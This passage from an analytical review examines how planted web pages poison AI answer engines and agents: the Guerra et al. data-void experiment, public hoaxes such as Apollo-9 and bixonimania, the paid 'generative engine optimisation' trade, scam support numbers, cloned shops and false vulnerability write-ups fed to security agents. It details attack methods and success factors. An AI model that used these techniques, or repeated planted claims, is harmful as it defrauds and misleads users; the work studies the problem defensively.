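| High | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56% |
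| Medium | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29% |
| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 41 pages with high or medium visibility, 33 appeared in at least one of the nine responses about them. Citation rates varied widely, even among pages on the long-established website. All nine responses about the green jackets cited the planted page, but none of the nine about a plan to use 5G towers to move people to the countryside did. Guerra and colleagues estimate that differences between individual voids accounted for nearly 37% of the variation their other factors could not explain, but they do not know what those differences were.

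### Which conditions made a difference?

Guerra and colleagues report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. High-visibility pages had 101 successes and 79 failures, for odds of 1.28, while medium-visibility pages had 55 successes and 134 failures, for odds of 0.41. The odds ratio between them is about 3.1, although high-visibility pages were only about twice as likely to succeed (56% against 29%).

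The published odds ratios come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The regression compares each condition with the average for its factor, so the odds ratio for breaking news is relative to the average of the five types of void.

| Condition | Success rate | Odds ratio | Clearly different from average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High visibility | 56% | 17.5 | Yes |
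| Medium visibility | 29% | 3.43 | Yes |
| Low visibility | 0% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Breaking news | 49% | 3.57 | Yes |
| Strategic new terms | 33% | 1.19 | No |
| Outdated terms | 29% | 1.10 | No |
| Fragmented concepts | 27% | 0.74 | No |
| Problematic queries | 19% | 0.29 | Yes |

The 17.5 for high visibility is relative to an average that includes the low-visibility pages. None of those pages succeeded, so the data cannot show how far below the others they belong, and the 17.5 depends on the estimate the regression produced for them. Comparing high with medium visibility directly is safer and gives an odds ratio of about 5. This is higher than the 3.1 from the raw counts because the regression also adjusts for the other factors and for differences between voids.

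The regression also assumes that visibility affects all three models equally, which the first table contradicts. Gemini's rate rose from 14% on a new website to 78% on an established one, but ChatGPT's rate was slightly lower on the established site. The difference may be because Gemini searched with Google, where the established site had a long history. This is a guess, because Guerra and colleagues could not determine which search index ChatGPT used.

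They found no detectable difference between the three models overall, but the same averaging affects this result. On the established website, Gemini showed the planted page about twice as often as ChatGPT, while on the new websites it did so only a third as often. A user could have reduced the risk by choosing the right model only if they knew which kind of website the attacker had used.

Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that breaking news did best because search engines favour recent pages and because each claim was attached to a real event. These voids were unusual for breaking news, however, because nobody was going to report on the color of small planes at an airshow. They were still open 25 days later, so the result is weak evidence about the first hours after a disaster.

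Guerra and colleagues suggest that problematic queries may have done worst because their loaded wording triggers the models' safeguards. The models may also have had enough prior information to treat the claims as doubtful, as GPT-4o mini did with the microchip theory about the Davos meeting. If so, some of these questions were data voids without being no-prior questions.

### Did it help to optimise the page?

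Before writing the pages, Guerra and colleagues looked for features that might lead an answer engine to retrieve and cite a page. They asked ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, a collection of hard research questions. Each question comes with a list of relevant pages, and the researchers used logs in ChatGPT's web interface to identify which of those pages ChatGPT had retrieved and cited. They then checked whether 15 features proposed in earlier work were more common on the retrieved and cited pages.

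Pages with concrete evidence were the most likely to be retrieved and cited. Pages that used correct technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval and 1.71 times the odds of citation. Statistics and references to other sources were also associated with higher odds of both. Polished prose was associated with lower odds, and pages stuffed with search terms had only 0.37 times the odds of retrieval. These are correlations across existing pages, so adding statistics to a page might not have the same effect.

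In the main experiment, 46 of the 56 planted pages had all five of the most promising features and the other ten had none. The features made no detectable difference. Pages with them had 0.91 times the average odds of success, which is well within the range of chance. A further test ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds. But with only ten pages in one group and such large differences between voids, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

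Aggarwal and co-authors found large gains from adding citations, but those gains were for a page ranked fifth. A planted page in a data void has few competitors, if any, so it has less to gain from outdoing them. This may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. If so, an attacker in a void needs less optimisation skill than a marketer in a crowded field.

### What counts as success?

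The 156 "successes" in this experiment include responses that may not have misled anyone. In seven, the planted page appeared only in the list of sources. The other 149 cited or used the page, but 40 of these attached a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unconfirmed or that no other source supported it. The remaining 109 responses, about 22% of the 504, repeated or cited the page without a warning.

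Tone matters more by this measure. The last column of the table combines two of Guerra and colleagues' results, and they did not test the combined figures for statistical significance.

| Tone of the question | Planted page appeared | Cited or used without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 15% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that users could not reliably protect themselves by asking in a more sceptical tone. That holds for how often the planted page appeared, where the differences were small enough to be chance. But when the page did appear, 41% of responses to sceptical questions carried a warning, compared with 16% for neutral ones, a statistically significant difference. Sceptical users still got an unqualified answer from the planted page about one time in seven.

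Gemini attached a warning to 18% of the responses in which it cited or used a planted page, while ChatGPT and Sonar Pro did so in about a third.

The 22% may still overestimate how often a false claim reached the answer. Guerra and colleagues scored a response as cited if its text linked to the planted page, and looked for the page's invented details only when there was no link. A response could therefore count as a success even if it took only something harmless from the page. For example, an answer that cited the "dual-proof login" page only for the idea of logging in with two steps would count, although it would be correct.

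Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured citation and repetition separately on ten Chinese and English answer engines. In their first test, 17.5% of responses cited one of their planted articles, but only 7.5% contained any of the articles' distinctive details. In a second test with different topics, the gap was much smaller, at 32.4% and 28.8%. Citation is therefore an inconsistent guide to what an answer repeats, and Guerra and colleagues' scoring does not show how closely the two matched in their study.

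### Does the wording of the question matter?

Someone who has heard a lot about a planted claim will probably use more of its vocabulary. To imitate this, Guerra and colleagues took the two phrases that best represented each planted page and worked them into the neutral question. For example, they added "relocation" and "rural development" to the question about 5G towers.

With these extra phrases, the planted page appeared in 38.7% of responses, up from 31% for the plain neutral questions. The rate rose for all three models, and most for ChatGPT, from 28.6% to 39.3%. Asking the models to look for newer discussions of an emerging topic raised the overall rate only to 33.9% and did not change ChatGPT's rate.

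These increases are small in absolute terms. The extra phrases added 13 successes in 168 responses, and Guerra and colleagues report no significance test for the increases. They also added both variants after noticing hints of an effect in early runs. Still, the direction makes sense, because a search containing more of a page's own words is more likely to find it. An attacker may therefore benefit from teaching people a whole vocabulary as well as a name.

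### How far does the 31% carry over?

The rates for each level of visibility are more useful than the overall rate, which depends heavily on how the researchers distributed the pages. They put fewer on low-visibility sites because they expected pages there to fail. If all 56 pages had been on the established website and had done as well as the 20 that were, the overall rate would have been 56%. If all of them had been on unsubmitted new sites, it would probably have been close to zero.

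Every question contained the planted term or claim, and some took the claim for granted. The 31% rate therefore applies only to people who have already picked up the planted idea and decided to look into it. The experiment did not measure how many people an attacker can bring to that point.

In their second test, Liu and colleagues published three articles on each of ten invented topics, using public platforms that answer engines often cite, and questioned all ten engines every day for a week. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or repeated detail. The citation rate of 32.4% is close to Guerra and colleagues' 31%, but the match is partly a coincidence, since the number of pages, the websites, the answer engines and the waiting time all differed. Still, this independent test shows that the basic result was not specific to one set of 56 pages.

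Liu and colleagues' results also support the finding on low visibility. In each of five matched comparisons, they put one article on a platform that answer engines often cited and a similar article on a platform that the engines rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first every time. Rarely cited platforms needed at least 20 articles before one appeared. On a self-hosted blog, 40 articles produced no citation within a week.

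Guerra and colleagues treat high visibility as expensive for an attacker because old and reputable websites are scarce, but an attacker can also post on somebody else's reputable website. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites and found that 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting as a new user.

How quickly a planted page reaches answers also matters, particularly for breaking news. Guerra and colleagues' results come from day 25, so they do not show how soon the pages first appeared. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Chinese answer engine Doubao cited an article about an invented concept within a day, while ChatGPT took three to five days. Doubao kept citing articles about the concept for at least four days after the researchers deleted them.

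An attacker who publishes more than one page might do better, so Guerra and colleagues describe their single-page results as a lower bound. When Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles per topic on a single platform, total citations rose about fivefold, from 24 with one article to 128 with 20. Each topic had a different number of articles, though, so the topics themselves may explain some of the increase.

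### Does the void itself make the difference?

Guerra and colleagues did not plant any pages on well-covered subjects, so their experiment cannot show that data voids are easier to exploit than other subjects. They acknowledge this and say a comparison would be difficult because success varied so much between voids that a handful of well-covered topics might differ for many reasons. Planting falsehoods about a subject such as vaccines would also raise ethical problems. Their closest test was a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails attached to the heavily reported Epstein case. It succeeded in one of nine responses, too few to draw a conclusion.

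Liu and colleagues' first test included topics with different amounts of existing coverage. Once an answer engine had cited one of their articles about an invented concept, it cited them in 62.9% of responses from then on. For an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely, the figure was 18.8%, as one would expect if competing pages crowd out planted ones. But it was only 36.4% for an invented product, which also had no earlier coverage. Liu and colleagues point out that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so they cannot isolate the cause.

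Other evidence suggests that good coverage does not help much once a false page reaches the top of the results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four simulated webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. The models had no prior knowledge of these subjects, but truthful articles were plentiful. The researchers then placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

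GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it. The truthful articles were still available and GPT-5 could keep searching, but it averaged only 6.6 searches and page visits per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article. The accuracy of a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, so the questions were answerable.

These were no-prior questions outside a data void. Shah and Ozgur put the false article in the top position themselves, whereas a real attacker would have had to outrank all those truthful articles. A data void may therefore help an attacker mainly at the search stage, by making the top position easy to reach. Once the false page is there, the number of truthful pages ranked below it may have less effect on how the model uses it.

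*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026) isolates the search stage in a system that designs proteins from a written request. The system searches a database of 712,248 records for the 16 whose descriptions most resemble the request, then builds the new protein partly from fragments of those records' proteins. The researchers planted a record whose description closely matched the request and checked whether it was among the 16 retrieved.

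A planted record reaches the top 16 only if it resembles the request more closely than the sixteenth-best genuine record does. Many genuine descriptions follow a standard template, so requests written in that template had very close genuine matches. The planted record reached the top 16 for 58% of those requests, compared with 97% of requests in ordinary language, which had weaker genuine matches. When Koilakos and colleagues repeated the search with smaller and smaller samples of the genuine records, the planted record's success rate rose steadily.

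This comes closer than the web experiments to changing only the amount of genuine material, but it is limited evidence about answer engines. It concerns one specialised system, and the test with smaller databases examined only what the system retrieved, not the proteins it produced. The system also ranks records purely by how well their descriptions match, so a planted record competes on equal terms with genuine ones. That isn't guaranteed in web search. Guerra and colleagues' 15 low-visibility pages had almost no competition, yet none appeared in an answer.

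## How have invented and little-known names been used to mislead answer engines?

Outside controlled experiments, journalists and scientists have staged public hoaxes to show that answer engines will describe things that do not exist. Marketing firms and scammers use the same method for profit. The hoaxes are easier to study because their creators explained their methods, but the commercial cases show what an attacker can gain.

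### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, China's state broadcaster CCTV airs a gala that exposes companies for mistreating consumers. The 2026 show featured a smart wristband called Apollo-9, which does not exist. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries CCTV's own account of the demonstration.

An unnamed industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from a shopping site. It cost 39.9 yuan, or about $5, according to the personal blog aritang. The insider entered details of the invented wristband, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared.

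Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot praised its health monitoring, repeated the invented features and said it suited older users and health enthusiasts. It had relied on one of the articles posted that morning. The speed is plausible, since Liu and colleagues saw Doubao cite an article about an invented concept within a day.

Up to this point, the question had included the invented name, as is typical when someone exploits a data void. The insider then published 11 more articles over three days: eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. When the insider next asked for smart health wristband recommendations without mentioning Apollo-9, two chatbots recommended it near the top of their lists.

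Many pages review real wristbands, so this second question was not a data void. It also required no priming, since the chatbots introduced the product's name to someone who had asked a general question. The product's obscurity probably still helped, because nobody had published a bad review of it.

Some retellings differ from CCTV's account. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that reporters created the wristband and that two models recommended it within hours after more than a dozen articles were published. CCTV says the insider created it and that the two recommendations came after three days of publishing. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes "AI poisoning" as a trade that embeds hidden instructions, but CCTV's account mentions only false advertising in ordinary prose.

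CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many it tried, how many left the wristband out, or how often it repeated the questions. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work within hours, but not how often it works. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said only that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. That could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because retrieval poisoning does not change the model.

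China Media Project places the CCTV broadcast in a coordinated state campaign in which "AI poisoning" covers ideological threats as well as false advertising. This political context is a reason to want more detail than CCTV gave, but a reporter in another country had already obtained a similar result with different chatbots.

### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether he could influence chatbots by publishing a post on his personal site called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimisation, had told him that companies were doing this through posts on their own websites. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he ranked himself first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. In Scientific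 American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says the rest of the ranking mixed invented reporters with real ones who had given permission.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Gemini copied it almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. The test cannot show which, because a chatbot that never found the page would give the same result as one that read and rejected it.

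Germain says his website gets little traffic, but a site with few readers can still be in a search engine's index. Guerra and colleagues' new, unsubmitted sites may not have been indexed, which could explain why their low-visibility pages failed completely and his did not.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain recalls that the chatbot she tested still named him as the champion. He thinks this was mainly because more pages mentioned his hoax by then, including a couple of blog posts and his BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If Germain is right, debunking a claim can strengthen the link between a name and a subject, and the first person to fill a void has an advantage over later ones.

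### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran a similar test with an invented eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review. The papers contained many obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included a statement that the whole paper was made up.

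In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions about bixonimania, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. As with Apollo-9, chatbots could introduce the invented condition to people who had never heard of it.

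Models in ClashEval often rejected absurd answers, so it is surprising that answer engines accepted such absurd material. This may be because the jokes were mostly in the names and acknowledgements, while the claim that screens can irritate the eyes sounded reasonable. A system that retrieves only part of a paper might never process the jokes. That would not explain the Apollo-9 case, where the quantum sensors were part of the product description.

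Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how information from the web gets into a model's answers. The first answers about bixonimania appeared within months of the papers, so they probably came from search rather than training. Later models could have learned about the condition in training.

The hoax also misled other scientists. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the papers as genuine in an article for the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, an answer engine searching for a more reliable source than a preprint could have found the claim in a peer-reviewed journal.

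### What happened after the hoaxes became news?

News coverage filled the voids quickly. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still received recommendations for Apollo-9 a day after the gala, but most chatbots later described it as not real.

Answers about which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs also changed. When Gizmodo asked Google, the AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT initially listed hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher first. It mentioned Germain's title only after Gizmodo asked for real information, and then dismissed it as fake, linking to his post and to follow-up articles.

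The aritang blog argues that coverage of the exposure became the main material about Apollo-9, and that the chatbots did not get better at detecting the deception. It also reports that a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili invented a different product the day after the gala and fooled AI models again. This second claim is weak evidence because the blog does not name the product or the models.

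Germain's other hoax, a post about traffic police who were supposedly skilled at hula-hooping, is better evidence. During his interview with Scientific American, the host searched Google for the subject and the AI Overview repeated the claims, describing an officer in Miami who directed traffic while keeping three hoops spinning. The BBC had already published the hot dog story by then, so exposing one hoax had not stopped Google from repeating another from the same author and website.

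If each correction applies to only one name, an attacker can easily get around it by inventing another. These hoaxes also came to light because their creators wanted reporters to expose them. A supplement seller who invents a product has no reason to tell a reporter, and a false claim about an obscure product may never attract enough attention for anyone to correct it.

### The trade in chatbot recommendations

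The program that promoted Apollo-9 is part of a larger industry called generative engine optimisation, which is legal in China. A provider that helps chatbots find accurate information about a client isn't poisoning anything, but several providers told CCTV's reporters about practices that go well beyond this.

One manager, whom CCTV identified only as Wang, said that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place any of them in the top three recommendations on any platform. He said the company had to keep publishing new articles to maintain a client's position because AI systems change every week. Another provider, Zhang, described building a chain of evidence so that a chatbot comparing sources would rate the client above its competitors. This strategy produces sources that appear independent but all promote the same client.

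Li, who runs the company behind the Liqing program, called the practice poisoning. He said businesses all did it while hoping others would not. A firm ranked first in Beijing, for example, would want to claim first place in all of northern China. He added that a client that could not improve its own position could still damage a rival's. A chatbot might recommend only five to ten phones, and Li argued that spending a few million yuan on poisoning was attractive when competitors might each spend 100 million or more a year on advertising.

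The costs are low for smaller clients too. China Media Project cites reporting by the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that three-month subscriptions cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). Li said websites had begun publishing hundreds of promotional articles a day for a few dozen yuan each. At that price, the 11 Apollo-9 articles would have cost a few hundred yuan.

The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and, during that time, appeared at the top of the list when users asked various AI assistants to recommend boiler brands. The method was to generate articles around the target keywords and post them from thousands of accounts. The manufacturer was real and its boilers may have been good, but users could not tell that it had paid for its position.

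Western companies also use self-promotion to influence chatbots, often with less effort. Germain cites a study in which users asked ChatGPT for the best option of some kind, and about 44% of the time it cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. He also mentions a cannabis gummy brand that got AI to describe its products falsely as "free from side effects". According to Gizmodo, AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew directly on press releases for the clinics that ranked highly.

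A test by the marketing firm Fractl suggests that AI models will often recommend an invented company once it appears in search results. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that Fractl placed a fake company alongside five real competitors in simulated results. Six of nine AI models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently identified the company as unverifiable and explained why it had left it out.

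Fractl supplied the search results, so the test does not show how hard it would be to get an invented company into real ones. A model can treat a lack of independent evidence as a reason not to recommend a company, though most of the models tested did not.

Financial markets offer larger rewards. An AI-generated digest of a Caixin Global article describes Chinese listed companies meeting with their public relations firms and GEO vendors before earnings announcements to plan what chatbots will tell investors. The vendors first record how chatbots answer likely questions, then use the platforms that chatbots draw from to publish articles favouring the company's preferred account. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see the tailored version.

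The vendors have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and it is hard to see how they could verify such a guarantee. But the timing makes sense, because no model has been trained on a company's results before their release, and few people write about a small company's results. Prepared articles may therefore have little competition in the first few hours.

Estimates of the industry's size differ widely. The Star quotes an iiMedia Research figure of almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) for China in 2025. Caixin Global's digest quotes a Global Info Research forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031. That implies a market of only about $1.3 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of iiMedia's figure for China alone. The two firms probably define GEO differently, so neither number reliably measures how much poisoning takes place.

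### Can a company's own website fill the gap?

Ahrefs, a firm that sells search optimisation tools, used an invented brand to test whether a small company's own website protects it against false claims (*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*). The brand's website had an official list of questions and answers, which a fake investigation on Medium contradicted.

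Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated the Medium article's false claims about who had founded the brand and where it was based. Another system never repeated the false claims but did not use the official website either.

Because the brand was invented, its website was no more accurate than the article. But a company's own site is normally the better source for its founder's name, and the five systems did not favor it. Models may have learned to give less weight to what companies publish about themselves, which helps when a company ranks itself first but does harm when it corrects a false claim. The test covered only one brand, so it is unclear how often a real company would face the same problem. The result still suggests that Li's offer to damage a client's rivals is a realistic threat to firms that few others have written about.

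### Famous companies and missing phone numbers

Scammers who use a real company's name don't have to prompt people to search for it, because its customers already do. Even a famous brand can have a data void around one detail, such as the phone number for a particular service.

Aurascape, an AI security company, announced in December 2025 that it had found what it believed was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend scam phone numbers for airlines as if they were official. The attackers placed false support and reservation numbers on the public web, including on government and university websites they had compromised, where the pages were highly visible. Gizmodo reports that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews were among the systems that gave out scam numbers.

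In September 2026, Israeli researchers described a larger campaign, which they named Dark Sourcery. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), their detection system found attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. The attackers published large numbers of posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages with false contact details. In some cases, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews then presented these details as the companies' own.

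Someone trying to change a flight may therefore get the number of a fake call centre. The operator offers to make the change, then asks for the caller's card details or charges far more than the airline would. The caller has less reason to be suspicious than if a stranger had called them, because they rang what appeared to be the official number.

The figure of 374 includes every brand that attackers targeted, whether or not chatbots gave out false numbers for it. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI closed the case because it could not reproduce the results consistently. Users may still have seen the numbers, since answers vary from day to day.

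Payment services have the same problem. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI-generated summary that gave Apple Pay users a false support number, which scammers used to ask for sensitive account information. Graphika, which sells analysis of online manipulation, links this to a wider campaign that also targets Venmo and Cash App users.

A model's general knowledge offers little protection here, because one phone number looks about as plausible as another. A model that has memorised the airline's official number could detect a mismatch, but it is less likely to have memorised a number for something specific, such as correcting a name on a ticket. The airline may not have a separate number for that, in which case a request for one would be a no-prior question even though the model's training data covers the airline well.

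Some of these cases may not be data voids. Companies often publish a main contact number, and scammers may sometimes succeed by outranking the official page.

### Shops that no longer exist

A void can also open when a reliable source disappears. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026, and its competitor Next absorbed it. The brand no longer had an official website, but customers kept searching for one. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found links to cloned Russell & Bromley shops in ChatGPT's shopping results.

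The clones copied the look of the original site and offered discounts of up to 80%. Their web addresses combined the brand's name with words such as "official" or "London". They took customers' orders and payment details but delivered nothing.

A model's training data could make this scam more convincing. Data from before 2026 may describe Russell & Bromley as a genuine retailer with an online shop but not mention that the shop had closed, so a cloned site would match that data.

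Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT by introducing misleading content into the data it relies on. That could mean training data or search results. Search results seem more likely, because only five months passed between the retailer's collapse and Ask Silver's report.

Ask Silver also found links to clones of the home furnishings retailer Dunelm, which still has an official website. This suggests that scammers can get a cloned shop into ChatGPT's results without a data void, although a void may make it easier.

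### How often do chatbots suggest risky shops?

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test of how often ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity mention risky shopping sites. Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiting, asked the chatbots about 151 brands, ranging from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions covered where to buy a brand's products, whether it shipped internationally and what regional websites it had. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

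*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026 and found that about 9% mentioned a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it, so chatbots recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers.

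The results fit the idea that gaps in coverage make these errors more likely. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. They were also more common in answers to questions about details that a brand might not have published, and appeared in 16% of answers about international shipping and regional websites. In one example, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official shop of the fashion brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's products were authentic. Stüssy is well known, so the gap was in coverage of its regional shops rather than of the brand itself.

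However, some of the errors were not retrieval poisoning. Podqi classified three kinds of site as risky: shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. A chatbot can recommend an abandoned address without any attacker's involvement, although a scammer could take it over later. The chatbots also sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. The 9% therefore measures how often shoppers might encounter a risky address, and the share caused by deliberate planting is probably lower.

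The rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Antipov gives no reason for the drop, and two rounds in one month are too few to establish a trend.

### Do these campaigns have victims?

Apollo-9 and the hot dog ranking were demonstrations, and nobody could lose money on the Apollo-9 wristband because it was not for sale. Bixonimania was also a demonstration, but it misled people who asked about their symptoms and contributed to a retracted paper. The fake call centres and cloned shops are criminal operations designed to take people's money.

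It is much less clear how many people have lost money because of an answer engine. Podqi used prepared questions instead of real shopping sessions, so its results do not show how many people followed a link or paid a scammer. NEWSru.co.il describes how the call centres in the Dark Sourcery campaign take money but gives no number of victims. Scammers also place the same phone numbers and shops in ordinary search results, so a loss alone would not show that a chatbot had sent the victim to the scam.

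Much of the evidence also comes from companies that benefit when the problem looks serious. Podqi sells brand protection, Ask Silver checks for scams, Aurascape sells AI security, and Fractl and Ahrefs sell help with getting noticed online. Their findings can still be right, and Podqi reported a falling rate even though this went against its commercial interest. Several firms also found false contact details or shops independently, which is good evidence that scammers' material reaches AI answers. Evidence about the number of victims would have to come from banks, police or the AI companies, which could compare reported losses with what users had asked.

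## What happens when the question is about something after the training cutoff?

A model's training data often includes a lot about the people and places involved in an event after the cutoff, but it cannot include what happened. For an election held last week, the data may cover the candidates, the voting system and the previous result, but not who won.

When a question is about a recent event or discovery, the gap in web coverage often closes quickly, unlike the gap around an obscure name. Reporters usually cover a major event within hours, although a reliable account of a newly discovered software flaw may take weeks. A question can therefore stop being a data void within days.

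The model's memory also protects it less, because the facts may have changed since the cutoff. False "updates" fooled GPT-5.5 in this way. The same weakness may have helped Guerra and colleagues' breaking-news pages, which had 3.57 times the average odds of success.

### Security agents that read public write-ups

*Poisoned Playbooks* examines this problem in computer security, where people often publish advice about a new flaw before anyone has confirmed it. Security teams are starting to use AI agents to judge whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. These agents search for write-ups on blogs, forums and code-sharing sites, then use them to plan their work. If a write-up falsely claims that a built-in protection makes the flaw harmless, the agent may dismiss a real danger.

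The attacker in this study could publish a false write-up but could not tamper with the model, the search system or the software being examined. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false write-up.

They began with 11 practice challenges, mostly from a Korean site whose puzzles have few write-ups in English. In some tests they gave the false write-up directly to the agent, and in others they added it to a copy of a database of 8,651 write-ups for the agent to search. In the successful attacks that used search, the false write-up had ranked at or near the top of the results. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it.

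Successful attacks changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, some pursued one that did not exist, and others identified the right kind of flaw but used a method that could not work. Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all adopted the false claim in every challenge used to compare them, where no correct write-up was available.

### The Verification Boundary

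The researchers explain these results by asking what evidence an agent could use to refute each claim. They call their classification the Verification Boundary. It has two inputs besides the claim c: S is the material in front of the agent, such as source code and configuration files, and K is the model's parametric knowledge. The level of the claim, L(c; S, K), follows from two conditions:

| Level | Condition | Meaning | Typical result |
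|---|---|---|---|
| L1, code-verifiable | verifiable(c, S) | The material in front of the agent can confirm or refute the claim. | Agents almost always reject a false claim. |
| L2, knowledge-verifiable | not verifiable(c, S), but assessable(c, K) | The material does not settle the claim, but the model knows enough to judge whether it is plausible. | The result depends on the model. |
| L3, runtime-dependent | neither condition holds | The answer depends on how software behaves when it runs, and the agent has no reliable information about that. | Agents almost always adopt a false claim. |

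For example, an agent can read a program's code to check whether the program filters dangerous input, but it can't tell from that code how a particular version of a separate database engine will behave. The agent may remember how that version behaves. If it doesn't, someone has to run the software to find out.

How often agents adopt a claim depends only on what they can check, not on whether the claim is true. One challenge used a write-up that made a false claim about a database. When the researchers gave the write-up directly to the agents, all three model families adopted the claim. In a test with normal search and tools, the agent also found code that contradicted the claim, and it rejected the claim.

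The formula has no term for competing write-ups, which the researchers discuss separately under "information monopoly". This omission matters for recent events because competing write-ups change more than anything else in the days after an event. A runtime-dependent claim with no competing write-up is close to a no-prior question in a data void.

### Old and new vulnerabilities

The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities, with one false claim about each.

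| Vulnerabilities | Software | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented before the cutoff | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| After the cutoff, with a claim about runtime behaviour that the model could not assess | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 7 of 7 |
| After the cutoff, with a claim that the model could assess | Redis | 0 of 1 |

The agent rejected the false claim about the Log4j flaw but adopted the one about the React flaw. Both flaws have the maximum severity score of 10, so severity does not explain the difference. The Log4j flaw dates from 2021, and many people had written about it by the time the model was trained.

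In the Redis case, an earlier model adopted the false claim, but a better model, Opus 4.6, rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. Although the flaw was new, the model could judge the claim using what it had already learned about Redis. GPT-4o mini similarly rejected the microchip theory about a Davos meeting held after its cutoff.

As models improve, a claim can therefore move from runtime-dependent to knowledge-verifiable, and retraining may eventually move the other seven. But each new model has a cutoff, and people will keep finding flaws after it. Some claims also concern the settings of one system, which may not appear in any training data.

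Agents could also make progress by testing more. None of the agents in the study tried to check the exact software version or probe how the software behaved, though either step might have exposed a false claim. The researchers accept that agents able to do this reliably could resolve some of the claims the study classes as runtime-dependent. Testing would help less with news, since an answer engine cannot run an experiment to find out who won an election.

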